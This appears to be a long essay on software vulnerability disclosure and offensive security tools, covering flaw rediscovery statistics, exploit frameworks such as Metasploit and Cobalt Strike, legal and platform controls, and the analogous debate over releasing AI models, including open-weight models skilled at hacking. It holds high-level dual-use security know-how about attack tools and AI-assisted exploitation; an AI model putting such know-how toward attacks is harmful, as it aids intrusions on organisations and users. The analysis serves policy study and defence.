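People reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, and 87 of these were already in the version the study started with. Of those 87, 51 were reported in the first three years and only 21 in the last three. Ozment and Schechter called this strong statistical evidence of a decline, but a slow one, since the median flaw in the original code survived for at least 2.6 years. Like Rescorla, they could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws.

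In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 2020. They found that both OpenBSD and the Firefox browser had become less vulnerable with age, and that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

These results are good evidence that people can use up the supply of flaws in a carefully maintained program. They do not refute the rest of Rescorla's argument, because the OpenBSD decline was about as slow as the one in his best case, and he thought disclosure was not worthwhile even then.

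### How often two people find the same flaw

A more direct way to estimate p is to count how often separate people find the same flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) did this in *Taking Stock* for 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four open-source products. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties reported it.

This happened to 12.7 per cent of the flaws overall. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android phones. It was 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that sample had only 57 flaws and the records were poor. They even omitted that two teams had found Heartbleed, the library's most famous flaw, within days of each other.

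In an earlier version of the study, Herr and colleagues mistakenly counted some duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice. Correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

The remaining figures are probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw after a patch is out, so the researchers could usually see only the rediscoveries that happened before then.

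In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND Corporation researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records of 207 exploits for flaws that their finders had meant to keep secret. The records came from a private group whose customers included governments. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had since become public. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws that were still secret when the year began. The figure was 0.87 per cent for the median 90-day period and about 40 per cent for the full 14 years.

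| | Herr and colleagues | Ablon and Bogart |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 2,679, reported to the makers of open-source software | 207 exploits from a private group, mostly for closed-source software |
| What counts as rediscovery | A second party reports the flaw | Someone outside the group makes the flaw public |
| Period covered | Usually from the first report to the patch | Up to 14 years |
| Main rate | 12.7% overall | 5.76% in the median year |

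Much of the difference comes from what the researchers compared. People who report flaws to Google often use similar tools on the same code, and some want the same rewards. A group that sells exploits to governments may look in different places, and it has no use for a flaw that others are about to find. Ablon and Bogart warned against applying their results to other kinds of collection.

Herr and colleagues accepted most of this but thought RAND's rates were too low, especially the 90-day figure. In their data, 9.5 per cent of Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of Android flaws had a second finder within three months.

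Ablon and Bogart's longer-term results are closer to those of Herr and colleagues than they look. Ablon and Bogart also estimated, from the 127 exploits with suitable records, that half became public within about five years. If outsiders found only 5.76 per cent each year, about 26 per cent would be public by then. Reaching half would take a yearly rate of nearly 13 per cent, almost the same as the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found. The 5.76 per cent figure is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, and it covers a different set of exploits, so it is a poor predictor of how long an exploit will stay secret.

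Rescorla's test requires knowing how often attackers find a flaw that a researcher has found, and neither study measured this. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws. Ablon and Bogart treated a flaw as secret until somebody mentioned it publicly, even if other attackers had been using it for years.

Their results also weaken Rescorla's claim that attackers' secrets leak after about a month. The average exploit in the survival analysis had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. A flaw attackers can use secretly for that long could easily do 12 per cent more damage than one a researcher discloses. Criminals who attack thousands of machines would probably have their exploits discovered much sooner than a group selling to governments.

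### How long a secret lasts

If others have a constant chance r of finding a secret flaw each year, the chance that they still haven't found it after t years is (1 − r)^t.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (Ablon and Bogart's median year) | 94% | 74% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all products) | 87% | 51% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 78% | 29% |

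At the lowest rate, someone who keeps a flaw secret for five years will probably still be the only one who knows about it, but at the highest rate someone else will probably have found it. The risk also grows with the number of flaws kept secret. A group holding ten flaws has a 55 per cent chance of keeping them all secret for a year at the lowest rate, but only an 8 per cent chance at the highest.

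The choice of period can change the result of Rescorla's test. Over one year at the lowest rate, disclosure reduces harm only if private attacks cost more than 16 times as much as public ones. Over five years at the highest rate, they need to cost only 0.4 times as much. (These figures leave out his discount for later harm.)

However, rediscovery does not happen at a steady rate. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. At a constant yearly rate of 21.9 per cent, only 6 per cent of Android flaws would have had a second finder within three months, but 20.2 per cent did. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that news of one flaw draws other people to the same part of a program, so some of these discoveries may not be fully independent.

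The early surge is a good reason for vendors to patch quickly, but it does not make immediate publication the better policy. In the earlier example of a vendor choosing a patch date, publishing at once was better than a 45-day deadline only if the chance that attackers already knew about the flaw was above 56 per cent. None of the measured rates is that high over a few months. The rates support private notice with a short deadline over both immediate publication and indefinite secrecy.

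Rescorla argued that if rediscovery is rare, a researcher who finds a flaw should assume that nobody has found it before. This is reasonable for new software, but the chance that someone has already found a flaw grows with the flaw's age. If attackers secretly found flaws at even the lowest rate in the table, there would be a 26 per cent chance that they already knew about one that had been in the software for five years.

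The formula leaves out theft. Even if a flaw is unlikely to be rediscovered, attackers can steal it from a holder that fails to protect it. Herr and colleagues point to the Shadow Brokers, who published attack tools taken from the US National Security Agency. One of the flaws the agency had kept secret made the WannaCry worm possible.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

An attacker who knows about a flaw still has to write an exploit. In Ablon and Bogart's data, this took skilled developers a median of 22 days. They finished almost a third of the exploits within a week, but a tenth took more than 90 days. Publishing the details of a flaw without exploit code would therefore delay similarly skilled attackers by only about three weeks.

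Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable exploit for an unpatched flaw in almost any target. If so, publishing one more exploit or fixing one more flaw does little to change what these attackers can do.

Unlike professionals, script kiddies cannot write their own exploits. Rescorla cited research by Browne and colleagues, who found that break-ins were relatively rare when attackers had only a description of a flaw and rose dramatically once a tool was available. The claim that attackers would have had the published material anyway is therefore much stronger for the details of a flaw than for a packaged tool, and for professionals than for everyone else.

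AI may be changing both parts of this. The data in the two rediscovery studies end in 2016 and 2017, before language models could search code for flaws. Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried flaws might have a high rediscovery rate if researchers all used the same techniques, as thousands of people running the same few models on the same code would. Silvanovich gave a higher risk of rediscovery as a reason for Google's shorter deadlines. If the rate rose to, hypothetically, 50 per cent a year, only 3 per cent of secret flaws would go five years without being rediscovered.

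A detailed description of a flaw is now almost as useful as a finished tool to people who can't write exploits but have access to an AI model that can.

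## Do defenders need public attack tools?

A ready-made attack tool reduces the skill and time an attack takes, and the people companies pay to test their defences want that as much as criminals do. Marcus Ranum thought defenders could manage without such tools, because a program can check for a flaw without exploiting it, as SATAN did. That works for a missing patch, but it doesn't help a company find out whether its staff would notice an intruder who had already got in. Testing that requires a red team, a group of people who behave like intruders, which includes hiding.

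### From L0phtCrack to Cobalt Strike

L0phtCrack, which L0pht released in 1997, recovers Windows passwords. Windows stores passwords in scrambled form, so the program scrambles guesses until one matches the stored version. DilDog co-wrote L0phtCrack and later rewrote Back Orifice, according to The Daily Swig's *Original developers invite OS community to develop further capabilities*.

L0phtCrack changed hands several times, as SecurityWeek's *Password Auditing Tool L0phtCrack Released Open Source* (2021) recounts. L0pht merged with @stake, which Symantec bought in 2004. Symantec stopped selling the program, and its original authors bought it back in 2009. They repossessed it in July 2021 after a later buyer, Terahash, fell behind on its payments, and they published the source code that October.

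Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, collects exploits in a common framework. The user chooses an exploit, a target and a payload (the code that runs once the attacker is in), which takes far less skill than writing the attack by hand. According to *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013), people usually turned newly public exploits into Metasploit modules very quickly, sometimes within hours. The framework is free, though its current owner, Rapid7, also sells a commercial version.

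Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, is mainly for use after a break-in. MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, classes it as a remote access tool and quotes its makers' description, "adversary simulation software". The operator gets a small program onto one machine and uses it to explore the network, collect passwords and move to other machines. It works much like Back Orifice, except that the program usually contacts the operator instead of waiting for commands, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. Cobalt Strike can also use Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords and other login data from a Windows machine's memory.

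| Tool | What a defender can learn | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| L0phtCrack | Which employees have passwords that are easy to guess | Working passwords from a stolen password file |
| Metasploit | Whether a flaw really lets someone in, and whether the fix works | Tested exploits that take little skill to run |
| Mimikatz | Which logins an intruder could take from one infected machine | Those logins |
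| Cobalt Strike | Whether staff and monitoring systems notice an intruder | A reliable, well-hidden way to control a network |

### The dispute over free tools

In 2019 Andrew Thompson of Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins, argued that there was "no viable justification" for releasing offensive tools to everyone. The quarrel that followed on Twitter had mostly died down by January 2020, when Caudill (2020) asked in *Utilitarian Nightmare* whether it was ethical to release tools that let attackers exploit flaws they otherwise could not.

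Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of Mandiant, took Thompson's side. In *Security community tools help intruders*, he wrote that defenders had spent a decade trying to make break-ins more expensive, while researchers were doing the attackers' development work for them. He said most intruders now used public tools, but gave no figures. He said even leading groups used them, though he could not tell whether those groups had set aside their own tools or had never had any.

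Bejtlich added that public tools make it harder to identify an attacker. Finding a tool that only one group uses is a clue to who broke into a machine, but that clue is lost once anyone can download the tool. He also worried that published tools reach criminals who will attack anybody, whereas the most capable groups are few and choose their targets. This was similar to Ranum's complaint about script kiddies.

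*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post replying to Thompson, argued that restricting tools would hurt the weakest defenders most, since they depend on free software to find their own weaknesses. It also argued that popular tools are the easiest to detect, because security companies study them and write signatures for them, so an attacker who uses one unaltered saves time but is more likely to get caught. It gave the example of Mimikatz, which many defensive products began to counter after its author published it.

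Another of the post's examples is weaker. The post credited the Shadow Brokers' release of the National Security Agency's tools with getting flaws fixed and helping careful organisations avoid WannaCry. But Microsoft released the patch that stopped WannaCry a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so publication can't have prompted it.

The post also said that most red teams its author knew kept their own tools private so that they would work for longer. This supports both sides of the debate. If professionals already test with private tools, they don't need public ones, although organisations that can't afford a red team might. But private tools work for longer because defenders can't recognise them, which suggests that publication improves detection.

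Bejtlich accepted that defenders learn from tests with public tools, and saw little point in asking researchers to keep their work private. He instead asked them to publish advice on detection and countermeasures with each tool. If researchers did this consistently, it would shorten the time during which attackers have a new tool that defenders can't yet recognise.

### Litvak's map of who uses what

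Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, thought that neither side had much evidence, so he mapped which attack groups used which open-source tools (Litvak, 2020, *VB2020*). He compiled the tools' code in many different ways and searched Intezer's malware database for the resulting patterns. This let him find borrowed code even when an attacker had built it into a larger program.

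Litvak checked 80 projects in this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020). Information Security Buzz (2020) put the total at 129. Attackers most often adopted libraries for injecting code into a running program's memory and tools for controlling machines remotely. The leading remote-control projects were Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar.

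The least skilled groups pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that revealed its origin. More capable groups, mostly criminals, adapted the tools to their needs. The most sophisticated, many of them working for governments, built public code into their own toolsets or used the frameworks sparingly. One such group, Turla, had for two years used Metasploit as its first step into a network. If the attempt failed, the victim found only traces of a program that anybody could have used. This supports Bejtlich's point about identifying attackers.

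The map shows which groups used a tool, but not what they would have done without it. Groups that pasted in code they didn't understand would probably have struggled to replace it. Turla seems to have chosen Metasploit for anonymity and could presumably have written its own tool instead. Litvak told The Daily Swig that criminals had a stronger reason than governments to borrow tools, because they had less money for development.

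Litvak had no hard data on the benefits of public tools and remained unsure about the ethics of releasing them. He had the most doubts about remote-control tools and frameworks, which include Back Orifice, because they give an attacker everything needed for the next break-in. He also found that attackers used tools less when they were complicated to operate, according to Malwarebytes' *VideoBytes* (2020), and advised authors to make their tools harder to use or easier to recognise. A harder tool would put off script kiddies, but also the small organisations that free tools are supposed to help. Making a tool easier to recognise avoids this problem, though a skilled attacker can remove the distinguishing marks.

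Publishing attack tools also let Litvak search for malware that reused their code. By searching for one of the public memory-injection libraries, Intezer found many samples of Lazarus group malware that security products had almost entirely missed.

### What happens after a Metasploit release

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for signs of Metasploit in four years of traffic to honeypots at about 50 sites. They ran Metasploit's exploits against one of their own honeypots, recorded the traffic from each attack, and searched the archive for anything similar. About 19,000 groups of recordings matched, but many clearly came from other programs.

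To remove them, the researchers kept only the groups whose busiest day fell within five days of the exploit's release in Metasploit, which left about 700. Attacks in these groups peaked one day after the release and had largely stopped a day or two later. The researchers had expected script kiddies to hear about a new exploit gradually and keep using it for weeks. They concluded that the attackers were organised, watched for new releases and immediately tried them on a large scale.

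Their method partly guaranteed this result, because an exploit that script kiddies took up a month after release would have had its busiest day too late to count. Some groups would also have passed by chance. If busiest days were spread evenly over the four years, about 140 of the 19,000 would have fallen within the right 11 days. In fact, 700 did, so some attackers probably were watching for releases. A looser test added 80 groups with a similar burst, but the counts were small throughout. Some of the attacks began before the official release, so a few attackers may already have had the exploits.

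*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly a ready-made exploit predicts attacks. The study examined 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 and counted those that attackers exploited within a year.

| Flaws | Number | Exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With published exploit code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
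| With an exploit in Metasploit or one of two similar frameworks | 283 | 37.1% |

As with Cyentia's figures, toolmakers and attackers may have picked the same flaws, so Jacobs and colleagues also fitted a model that accounted for each flaw's vendor and type. In this model, published code multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 4.5 (e^1.50), and a framework exploit multiplied them by about 7.4 (e^2.00). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On a podcast transcribed in Kenna Security's *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?*, Jacobs explained that a Metasploit exploit is "incredibly easy to run".

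These figures fit the view that packaging helps attackers more than code alone, but they don't prove it. The model didn't account for whether the attacks or the framework exploit came first, and toolmakers have a good reason to add exploits for flaws already under attack, since testers' clients worry about those. The percentages also imply that only about 105 of the 921 exploited flaws had a framework exploit. Removing every framework would therefore have left attackers with nearly 90 per cent of the flaws they used, although the rest may have accounted for a disproportionate share of victims.

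### Export controls, a criminal law and GitHub

Governments have tried to limit attack tools without banning security testing. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software" to the list of controlled goods, mainly because companies had been selling spying tools to repressive governments.

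In 2015 the United States proposed rules to apply these controls, and security companies objected that researchers might need an export licence to tell a foreign vendor about a flaw. The government withdrew the proposal and went back to negotiate the controls with the other members. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the controls.

The export controls mattered little to the dispute over free tools, because they never applied to software available to anyone without restriction. A programmer could give an attack tool to the whole world without the licence that a company might need to sell a similar one to foreign customers it had checked. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* cited the Wassenaar exemptions as evidence that governments had come to accept such tools. This is an overstatement, since the 2017 exemptions were for sharing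 information about flaws and incidents.

Germany's law targeted the tools themselves. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to outlaw programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer crimes. Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, made it a crime to produce or distribute a program whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data, when done in preparation for such an offence. Security researchers feared the law would apply to their ordinary tools. The German developer of KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, stopped work on it, and programmers abroad took it over.

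In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court removed much of the uncertainty by ruling that the law applied only to programs whose makers intended them for crime, not to every program criminals might find useful. Metasploit would be safe under this test, but Back Orifice would be a harder case because its makers named legitimate uses while giving it features that mostly helped intruders. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* discussed both the convention and the German law and reported no known prosecution of a security researcher. The law therefore seems to have discouraged some honest developers for two years while having little effect on public tools.

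Code-sharing sites can remove exploit code faster than courts can. In March 2021 a researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted proof-of-concept code on GitHub for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server. Microsoft had released patches eight days earlier, but many organisations had not installed them, and attackers were already breaking into Exchange servers in large numbers. GitHub removed the code within hours. Critics accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner, because it hosted many exploits for other companies' products.

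GitHub then consulted researchers and changed its rules in June to explicitly allow exploit code and tools with both good and bad uses. It banned using the site itself to carry out attacks, such as to deliver malware. It could still restrict a tool in rare cases of widespread abuse, and authors could appeal. The new rules clarified what researchers could post. The removal in March probably gained administrators little time, because other working exploits for the same flaws appeared within days.

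### Stolen copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike's makers vetted buyers, but criminals got the tool anyway. By December 2019, most Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet were using cracked versions or licence keys, according to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*.

In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares warnings among health organisations, went to a US court over stolen copies of Cobalt Strike that criminals were using to spread ransomware. The court's order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the criminals' servers offline, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

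Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, published in March 2025, reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. It puts the average time between finding a server and taking it down at less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In July 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those addresses were taken down.

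Fortra has a commercial interest in showing that it controls its product, and it reported the fall in copies "observed in the wild" only as a percentage. Observed copies would also fall if criminals got better at hiding their servers. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) and *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike remained the dominant offensive tool in 2024 and 2025. It could have remained dominant despite the fall Fortra reported if it had started far enough ahead of its rivals.

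Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reported that Sliver had overtaken Cobalt Strike for first place among the servers that criminals use to control infected machines, after a rise of 58 per cent. Sliver is a free, open-source tool for red teams that does much the same job as Cobalt Strike. Some criminals may have switched to it because stolen copies of Cobalt Strike had become harder to keep running, though a change in ranking can't show why anyone switched. The total number of control servers fell by 30 per cent over the same period, so Sliver's growth did not offset the declines elsewhere.

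Zorz (2026) reported in *Cobalt Strike licenses revoked by Fortra after security incident* that in December 2026 Fortra revoked every Cobalt Strike licence key after a security incident and began sending customers new ones. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance* (2026) announced a version that has the same functions as the previous one but rejects the old licences. The makers of a free tool have no keys to revoke, but revocation does not disable copies that criminals have altered to skip the licence check.

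### Vetting buyers or releasing to everyone

Vetting did not keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, but it helped Fortra respond. Fortra had never licensed the stolen copies, so it could ask a court and internet providers to act against them. Sliver's makers let anyone copy their program, so nobody can object to the copies themselves, though police can still pursue people who commit crimes with it.

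Vetting mainly burdens defenders who are poor or unknown. A hospital with one administrator may be unable to pay for Cobalt Strike, and an independent researcher may not pass the checks. A closed tool is also harder for outsiders to study, and Litvak's method for finding hidden malware relied on the source code. A vendor could reduce this problem by giving copies to companies that make detection products.

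Vetting probably works best for a tool that does something no free program can do, because criminals who fail the checks must steal the tool or build their own. AI companies are relying on this when they give only approved users access to a model that finds flaws. Vetting works much less well once free substitutes exist. Free password crackers had been available for years when L0phtCrack became open source in 2021, so keeping its code private would have protected almost nobody.

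## The same argument over AI research and model weights

AI developers also have to choose between vetting users and releasing their work to everyone. In February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word), but held back the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it did so because it was concerned that people would use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term it took from computer security.

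### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying for the training, or train it further for their own purposes. OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for running the model and the weights of a version about 8 per cent of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

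The company knew that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss what such models might do. In May it adopted a schedule it called staged release. It published larger and larger versions, shared the largest with outside partners studying the risks, and released the full model in November.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind these models, wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and up to about $100,000 to make a copy. He thought this delay was useful because releasing the model without warning would be like publishing a zero-day. But a foreign government that wanted to spread disinformation, which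 was the misuse he thought most likely, could afford to make a copy, while small organisations that might have built defences could not.

Other critics thought the delay was pointless. By August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replica of GPT-2. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. He reasoned that large models were the best tools for recognising their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for the delay to help much, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

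Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington defended releasing Grover, a model his team had built specifically to write fake news. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, he borrowed the security idea of threat modelling, in which defenders study the attacks an adversary might use. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build something better. Grover could also tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy. Even so, his team first gave the largest version only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them, and checked each applicant. Zellers disliked this arrangement because it was slow and relied on rules his team had made up itself.

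When it released the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone do it. Its partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, since the gain in credibility was so small.

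OpenAI also released a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. For example, if the detector also flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and one text in a hundred came from GPT-2, about 84 per cent of the flagged texts would have been written by people.

The absence of visible misuse could mean the delay worked or GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Other groups had released larger models since August, apparently without much harm, which makes the second explanation more likely. But three months is a short time, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

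### Who gains from publication

Both sides in this dispute had taken their arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments still worked for AI research. They noted that Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had criticised OpenAI's caution, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later defended the immediate release of his own team's model by arguing that such models were dangerous and researchers therefore needed access to them.

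Shevlane and Dafoe first considered how much publication helps an attacker. It adds little if attackers would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from one another. It also adds little if they don't read research or if using it takes skills and equipment that the paper doesn't provide. Defensive research can help attackers too. Grover's makers found that when they used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect.

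Publication most helps attackers who can use a piece of knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what a researcher publishes. An original insight helps highly skilled people who had nearly reached it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. This fits Howard's dilemma, since a government with $100,000 to spend had little need for GPT-2's weights.

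Defenders also benefit from publication only if they can use the information and did not already know it. The benefit depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A warning is useless if the danger is already obvious, and a company such as Facebook, with many AI researchers of its own, may have already made the discovery.

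Shevlane and Dafoe thought these factors usually favoured publishing software flaws, at least once the vendor had had time to prepare a patch. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. They contrasted software flaws with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

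They expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The "vulnerability" was people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. A program might detect the fake, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people.

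They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, so their result alone doesn't justify secrecy, even where it holds.

Their contrast between patching software and changing social habits is probably too sharp. Organisations in Cyentia's data took months to fix most of their machines, so patches do not spread as easily as Shevlane and Dafoe suggested. Some social habits are also easy to change. For example, a company can require staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money. Still, a software vendor can write one fix for all its users, while each company has to adopt the call-back rule for itself.

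### A bug, a design weakness and a faked voice

Back Orifice falls between the two cases that Shevlane and Dafoe compared, because it attacked software through a design weakness and not a bug.

| | Software bug | Design weakness | Misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The sendmail flaw of 1993 | The powers that Windows 95 and 98 gave every program | A faked voice on the telephone |
| Who can fix it | The vendors | Microsoft | No single organisation |
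| What a fix requires | Correcting the code | Redesigning the system, at the risk of breaking other software | Changing how people check who is speaking |
| What the fix does to the published tool | Stops it on patched machines | Stops it on machines with the new design | Protects only people who adopt the new check |

OpenAI had made GPT-2 itself, and the weakness the model could exploit was in how readers judge what they read. Publishing it could warn the public, as Sir Dystic had wanted to do with Back Orifice, but there was no vendor to pressure into issuing a patch, as there is with most software flaws. The case for publication therefore had to rest on helping people build detectors and understand the danger.

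Nobody can recall an exploit once it is public, but a patch gradually makes it useless. Model weights do not become useless in this way. When OpenAI built GPT-3, a much stronger model, in 2020, it kept the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests to the model. In a later comment to the US government, OpenAI quoted its original reasoning that it could not adjust access to an open model that "turns out to have harmful applications".

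Withholding a model's weights works only until they leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of how developers release models. The study also estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Security researchers can base a deadline on how long a patch should take, but there is no similar way to decide how long society needs to get used to convincing fakes.

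The analogy fits much better when an AI model's dangerous ability is finding software flaws, because the harm then comes through bugs that vendors can patch. But a patch removes only one bug, and an attacker can use the same model to look for another. Patching would make the model useless to attackers only if defenders found nearly all the flaws it could find.

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted AI researchers to consider analogies from several fields, including biology, which has rules for research that others could turn into weapons. But *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes a large economic difference between making a biological weapon and running an AI agent that breaks into computers. Rules that depend on laboratories and materials being hard to obtain would do little about a program that runs on rented computers.

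### Open weights and marginal risk

The dispute over GPT-2 has since become a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers and businesses like them because they usually cost less and can be retrained for special purposes. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers the clearest argument for them to be that they prevent a few companies from concentrating power. It describes Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic as the leading figures on opposite sides of the dispute. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

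People usually judge a release by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is the AI version of asking whether attackers would have had the tool anyway. The test is sensible but hard to apply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with what people could already use, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) called the added risk "unclear".

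The strongest recent test case is a series of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, similarly found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as a closed model from February, but significantly weaker than the best American models.

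Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company decided to run safety tests before releasing the weights because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, it gave access only to selected security partners, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The staged release was much like GPT-2's but lasted weeks instead of nine months, and by late September anyone could download the model.

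Anthropic objected to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. It had given its own flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to chosen defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued that GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities but no meaningful safeguards, and that its release significantly increased what attackers could do. They acknowledged that defenders could benefit from it too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

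How much risk GLM-5.3 adds depends on what attackers would otherwise use. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5 per cent at finding known flaws, higher than two leading closed models, and scored just below them at writing exploits. These scores alone understate what attackers gained. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models and can shut down accounts, but it has no such control over a copy of GLM-5.3 running on somebody else's computer.

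Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, considers this difference decisive. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he wrote that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets to the companies watching, and that this risk had helped deter them until GLM-5.2 removed it. If Saxe is right, an open model can add a lot of danger even when an equally capable closed model already exists.

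Saxe nevertheless wants American companies to release more open weights. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argued that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they ship it, and that AI tools for tricking people had been available for several years without transforming crime. His argument is convincing for large software companies but weaker for small firms and home users, who cannot check anybody's code and have to wait for updates. Saxe also wants defenders to have wide access to closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse. That would give defenders most of the same benefit, so his case for open weights depends more on his other reason, the risk that American companies will abandon the market.

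For image generators, there is evidence of harm. Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. No patch can undo this, and having the same tool does not protect potential victims. The update found that removing harmful material from the training data is one of the more robust ways to prevent misuse, though such methods are still generally immature. This approach suits images of abuse better than hacking, because a model trained without material on exploits is also less useful to defenders.

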